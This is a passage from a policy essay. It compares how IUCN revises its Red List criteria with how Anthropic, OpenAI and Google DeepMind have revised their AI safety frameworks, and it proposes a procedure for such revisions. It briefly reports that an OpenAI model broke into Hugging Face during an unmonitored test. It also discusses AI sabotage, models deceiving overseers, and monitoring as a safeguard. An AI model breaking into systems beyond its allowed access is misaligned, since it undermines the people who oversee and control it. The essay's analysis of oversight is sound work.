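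A change in the guidelines can also move a species to another tier. Under the guidelines since 2006, assessors should measure the extent of occurrence as the area of the whole polygon around a species' locations, although the standard lets them leave out large gaps, such as the sea between islands. Suppose a lizard lives on three islands with 4,000 km² of land between them, inside a polygon of 25,000 km². The lizard is within the 5,000 km² limit for Endangered under criterion B1 if assessors leave out the sea, but over the 20,000 km² limit for Vulnerable if they include it, though it might still qualify under another criterion.

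In 2010 IUCN added advice on forecasting declines by combining climate models with models of the conditions a species needs, and it extended this advice in 2024. For example, a mountain flower whose numbers are stable today is Endangered under criterion A3 if the models project that it will lose 60 per cent of its habitat within three generations and the assessor expects the population to shrink in proportion. The wording of A3 is the same as in 2001, but assessors now have an agreed way to make the forecast.

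The 2022 decision to stop using Near Threatened for species solely because they depend on conservation moves some species to a lower tier. An antelope species that is numerous behind well-guarded fences would move to Least Concern, although nothing about the species has changed. Assessors should record such a move as non-genuine, so that it doesn't count as a recovery in the Red List Index.

Updating the guidelines can therefore have the same effect as adding a rule to the standard, as it does for the lizard. IUCN may eventually change the standard's wording on range to match the guidelines. Akçakaya and colleagues give this as an example of a small change that could go through a quicker procedure, which IUCN is still working out.

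### Six conditions for a major change

New criteria, new measures and new thresholds would have to meet a higher bar. Akçakaya and colleagues propose conditions such as these:

1. There is a causal reason to expect the proposed measure to predict extinction within 10 to 100 years, and a statistical link between the two.
2. Researchers have measured that link without relying on the species' existing Red List tiers.
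3. They have considered false alarms as well as missed cases.
4. Tests on past cases or simulated species show that the new measure reduces uncertainty or puts some species in a higher tier.
5. Assessors can use it in practice for several groups of species, and in principle for most life other than micro-organisms.
6. Each tier continues to represent about the same level of risk.

The second condition prevents a circular test. A new measure that closely matched the existing tiers would be mostly redundant, and if it didn't match them, either the measure or the tiers could be wrong. The fourth condition follows from the rule that the highest tier stands. Under that rule, an extra criterion that never gives a higher tier than the others can't change any listing.

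Some researchers want a criterion based on genetic diversity, and their proposal illustrates how the conditions work. Akçakaya and colleagues reply that low genetic diversity is associated with extinction risk mainly in small populations, at about the sizes where criterion D already applies. A genetic criterion would mostly identify species that are already listed. They accept that some genetic measures may reveal dangers further in the future, but those dangers fall outside the 10 to 100 years that the conditions allow.

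As far as Akçakaya and colleagues know, no published proposal for a major change meets all six conditions. This could mean that the proposals are weak, but critics can also argue that the conditions block reforms the Red List needs, and they have a fair point about neglected species. Graham Edgar complained that the criteria miss threatened marine invertebrates because so few people monitor them. Anyone proposing a better criterion for sea snails would need to show a statistical link with extinctions, but the lack of monitoring also means that few sea snail extinctions are on record. IUCN admitted in 2001 that it had no formal justification for its present thresholds, so they never had to pass such a test.

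The bar for changing existing thresholds still seems right, because such changes could move thousands of species between tiers at once and disrupt national lists. It seems too high for adding a new criterion for species the present ones can't handle. IUCN could try such a criterion for several years and publish the result beside the official tier without changing it. It has already done something similar with the Green Status, which answers a common complaint about the Red List without changing the criteria.

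### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to log what changed. This is good practice, but outsiders have no right to comment first.

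| Version | Date | Additions and clarifications | Removals and narrower rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First thresholds and safeguards | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint; prespecified tests go |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two AI research thresholds in place of one | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
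| 2.2 | May 2025 | | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk Reports, a safety roadmap and a category for sabotage by AI | The implied promise to pause and the lower AI research threshold go |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | New wording for the automated research threshold; a statement that Anthropic may pause in other situations too | |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The trust can request outside review | |
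| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a Risk Report | A narrower automated research threshold; fewer staff see the full reports |

The change to testing in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy resembles the way IUCN separates its standard from its guidelines. Anthropic had found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold required. It therefore asked its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from the threshold, using the best tests available at the time. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing couldn't yet support an exact figure. Unlike Anthropic, IUCN publishes one set of measurement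 rules for all assessors and records when each rule changed. Without a similar system, a reader can't easily tell whether two Anthropic models got different results because their abilities differed or because the tests did.

Anthropic's automated research threshold is the clearest case of a definition that has changed repeatedly. In February 2026 it described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July, when the company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version specifies how the threshold applies if AI tools speed up research while something else slows it down.

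Suppose AI capabilities improved by 10 points a year at their fastest before AI helped with the research. A shortage of chips would now cut that to 5 points, but AI tools raise it to 11. The tools have more than doubled the pace, yet 11 is only slightly above the old record of 10, so the model doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that progress in this situation might continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is supposed to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. The drawback is that the tools are as powerful as they would be without the shortage. If it ended and they multiplied the normal pace by the same factor, progress would jump to 22 points a year. Anthropic can count an expected doubling as well as an observed one, but it would have to predict the end of the shortage.

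### OpenAI's framework since 2023

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version removed two of the four risk levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a danger. The old Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) described the removal of persuasion as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

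OpenAI said it removed persuasion because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* rejects this argument. It accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI, and it notes that OpenAI's own model o3, when asked, recommended bringing persuasion back as a research category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is otherwise very critical of the company but agrees with the removal, because it considers models deceiving the people who oversee them a greater worry than models changing people's opinions.

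Whoever is right, the removal interrupted the series of ratings. OpenAI's separate May 2026 framework for legal requirements covers harmful manipulation again, but not as a tracked category with the old four levels. Researchers therefore have no continuous ratings to show whether OpenAI's models became more dangerous in this respect between 2023 and 2026.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September OpenAI rated Astra under the existing framework. Four weeks later it published early guidelines for safety cases in training and said it was working on a framework to codify them. In November it described its safeguards from research to release. It does not seem to have published the rewritten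 framework by early December.

Around the start of December, OpenAI also proposed that all leading developers adopt shared thresholds and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, the thresholds would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would change as confidence in safety improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI has left the exact thresholds open. Shared thresholds would make companies' ratings much easier to compare, but a limit that rises with human ability could rise whenever people got better tools, so it would need a dated baseline.

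Google DeepMind (2025) also revised its definitions, sharpening its Critical Capability Levels in September 2025 and adding another kind of level, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas the following April. Adding a level harms comparisons less than removing one, because models can keep their place on the existing levels. Sharpening a definition can do more harm than either if the label stays the same, since readers may not notice that it now refers to a different ability.

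### Learning from experience or loosening the limits

These revisions could mean that developers are learning to write better thresholds, or that they relax thresholds when their models get close to them. We can't tell which from timing alone, because a developer often discovers that a threshold is badly worded only when it has to apply it to a real model, so honest corrections would also tend to happen when models are near a threshold. The direction of a change and the reason for it are better evidence.

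OpenAI's August announcement supports the more favourable reading, because it made some rules stricter. One of its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI had not been monitoring it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI responded with a costly new requirement to monitor all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors sample every token (a word or piece of a word) and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

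Anthropic also loosened some of its rules because it changed its mind about the danger. It had chosen self-replication as a trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more, and later decided that the trigger was too strict. Anthropic can also point out that it rewrote the policy in February 2026 before reaching the higher levels. It could have kept those levels and defined their safeguards to be easy to meet, which outsiders would have found harder to spot, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

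Two of Anthropic's other changes look more like loosening. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons were more likely to get at an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't seem to depend on anything the company had just learned. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the lower of its AI research thresholds, in the same month that it found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold.

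Anthropic gave three reasons for the February rewrite: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate was against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged its own strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". These are serious practical problems, but none is evidence that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. Williams and Freund add that the rewrite removed nuclear and radiological risks without an explanation. They think Anthropic may have decided that these were unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

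OpenAI has likewise dropped promises it found inconvenient. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2023 version promised that independent auditors would check the company's risk ratings, but OpenAI ignored that promise. The 2025 version requires outside review only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. The essay calls the new wording weaker but more honest, and criticizes OpenAI for saying much less than before about forecasting when its models will reach a threshold.

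Each reading fits part of the record. Most changes to test methods look like learning, since tests go out of date and the companies gave technical reasons for replacing them. Several changes to what a threshold requires look like loosening, even if the companies had understandable reasons. Williams and Freund defend the February rewrite as more honest. That is a good argument for admitting that a company has dropped a commitment, but it doesn't show that the remaining safeguards are sufficient.

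It also matters who maintains the definitions between revisions. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. IUCN has a standing committee that maintains the guidelines and decides petitions, so the meaning of "location" does not depend on a company's staffing decisions.

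### Safety cases in place of fixed tiers

Both companies are moving towards safety cases, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use. The basic idea, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), is that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about how to make them for AI is still young. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because AI models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability.

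The main advantage of a safety case is flexibility. Anthropic recommends, for example, that a developer make a strong argument that its AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. For a weak model, the argument can be short and rest mostly on what the model can't do. For a stronger one, the developer would need some combination of restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people. A fixed list of safeguards written in 2023 could easily have required the wrong ones for a model in 2026. A safety case also lets a developer discuss ambiguous test results openly, whereas with tiers it has to report the model as either "over" or "under".

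This approach makes risk assessments harder to compare, and Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good one is. Suppose one company argues that its model is too weak to sabotage anything, and another argues that its much stronger model is closely monitored. Both could conclude that the risk is acceptable, and a reader would have no simple way to tell which model was safer. If the second company's next argument relied on the model's good character instead of on monitoring, it would be just as hard to tell whether the risk had risen. A weaker argument on page 90 of a report is also harder to notice than a drop in tier from Critical to High.

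Criterion E of the Red List suggests a compromise. Assessors can build a separate population model for each species, with whatever threats and biology are relevant, but every model has to produce a probability of extinction over a set period. IUCN then compares that probability with the same thresholds for every species. AI developers could likewise choose how to argue each safety case, but they would have to end it with the probability that the model contributes to severe harm within a year of release, in bands such as "below 1 in 10,000" and "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000". Developers would rightly object that they can't estimate such probabilities well, but even rough bands would let outsiders see when a company's own estimate had gone up.

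Developers can also keep capability tiers when they adopt safety cases. Anthropic has kept thresholds that determine when it thinks a developer should make a safety argument, but has mostly given up the fixed list of safeguards. Keeping the tiers as a trigger preserves a simple record of what models can do, which people can compare over time even if the safety arguments differ.

### A procedure for revising a scheme

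A developer needs to revise its criteria more often than IUCN, because the technology changes faster. It can still avoid most of the damage by following a few rules:

1. **Separate documents.** It keeps the definitions of tiers, the test methods and the required safeguards in three documents, each with its own version number. New test methods can come into force at once. New definitions need notice and a period for comment.
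2. **One decision for each change.** The board approves or rejects each change separately, so that a popular addition doesn't help a doubtful removal to pass.
3. **Re-rating of past models.** The developer applies the new definition to a fixed set of older models, including some on each side of the old threshold.
4. **Two published ratings.** For at least a year, every new model gets a rating under the old definition as well as the new one.
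5. **More evidence for lower requirements.** A change that makes rules stricter needs only a stated reason. One that makes them looser needs evidence that the danger is smaller than the developer had thought or that other safeguards cover it, and an outside reviewer must agree. It can't apply to a model that the developer is already assessing.

Re-rating matters because an unadjusted comparison can hide a trend. Suppose 6 of a developer's 10 models are over a threshold in 2026. The developer then raises the threshold, and in 2027 finds 7 of 12 models over it. The share seems to have barely changed, from 60 to 58 per cent. But if only 4 of the original 10 models are over the new threshold, the share has risen from 40 to 58 per cent.

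Some of the conditions for changing the Red List would also help in deciding whether to accept a new AI threshold. Developers can compare the threshold with a more demanding test, count the false alarms and missed cases, and check that a tier still represents about the same level of danger. There are too few catastrophes to show a statistical link, so developers should at least explain how the ability could lead to the harm.

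Anthropic already accepts part of the fifth rule for its safety roadmap. It says it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve it. Extending that promise to thresholds and safeguards would need only a small change in wording but would be much harder to carry out.

These rules could freeze bad thresholds in place, as critics say of the Red List. A company might also stop publishing detailed definitions if it knew they would be hard to weaken. The rules reduce these risks by letting clarifications and stricter criteria through quickly, and by setting an end date for double ratings. A developer could still drop a requirement for competitive reasons, but it would have to record "competition" as the reason and could not present the change as an improvement in measurement.

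### The February 2026 revision under this procedure

Anthropic's removal of its lower AI research threshold is a good test case. That threshold, AI R&D-4, covered models that could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. If a model had crossed it, the company would have had to write an affirmative case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund report that the new policy has only the higher threshold and no longer commits the company to writing such a case.

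Under the first two rules, Anthropic would have split this into a change of definition and a change of required safeguards. The board would also have voted on it separately from the new Risk Reports, which few people would have opposed.

Opus 4.6 would then have needed two ratings. Under the old definition, the model was below the threshold, but Anthropic had trouble ruling out that the model had crossed it. Under the new one, it was presumably further below, since doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doing a junior researcher's job. Anyone who saw only the second rating could conclude that Anthropic had become more confident about the model, when it had changed the definition.

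The fifth rule is the hardest for the revision to meet. Anthropic's general reasons for the rewrite do not show that a model able to replace junior researchers is less dangerous than the company had believed. Its best defence is that the new category for sabotage by AI covers much of the same danger and applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible. Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe the abilities of models in that category, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to be able to make a strong argument that these models won't cause a catastrophe, but doesn't commit to doing so. If it had, an outside reviewer might well have accepted the new category as a replacement for the old threshold. Until it did, the procedure would have kept the old threshold in force alongside the new one.

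Keeping the old rating would have required little new research. Anthropic could save a set of tasks it gave to newly hired researchers in 2025, along with their results and completion times, and test each new model on them. The tasks would become too easy to show how far models had advanced, but they would still show when a model first crossed Anthropic's 2025 threshold.
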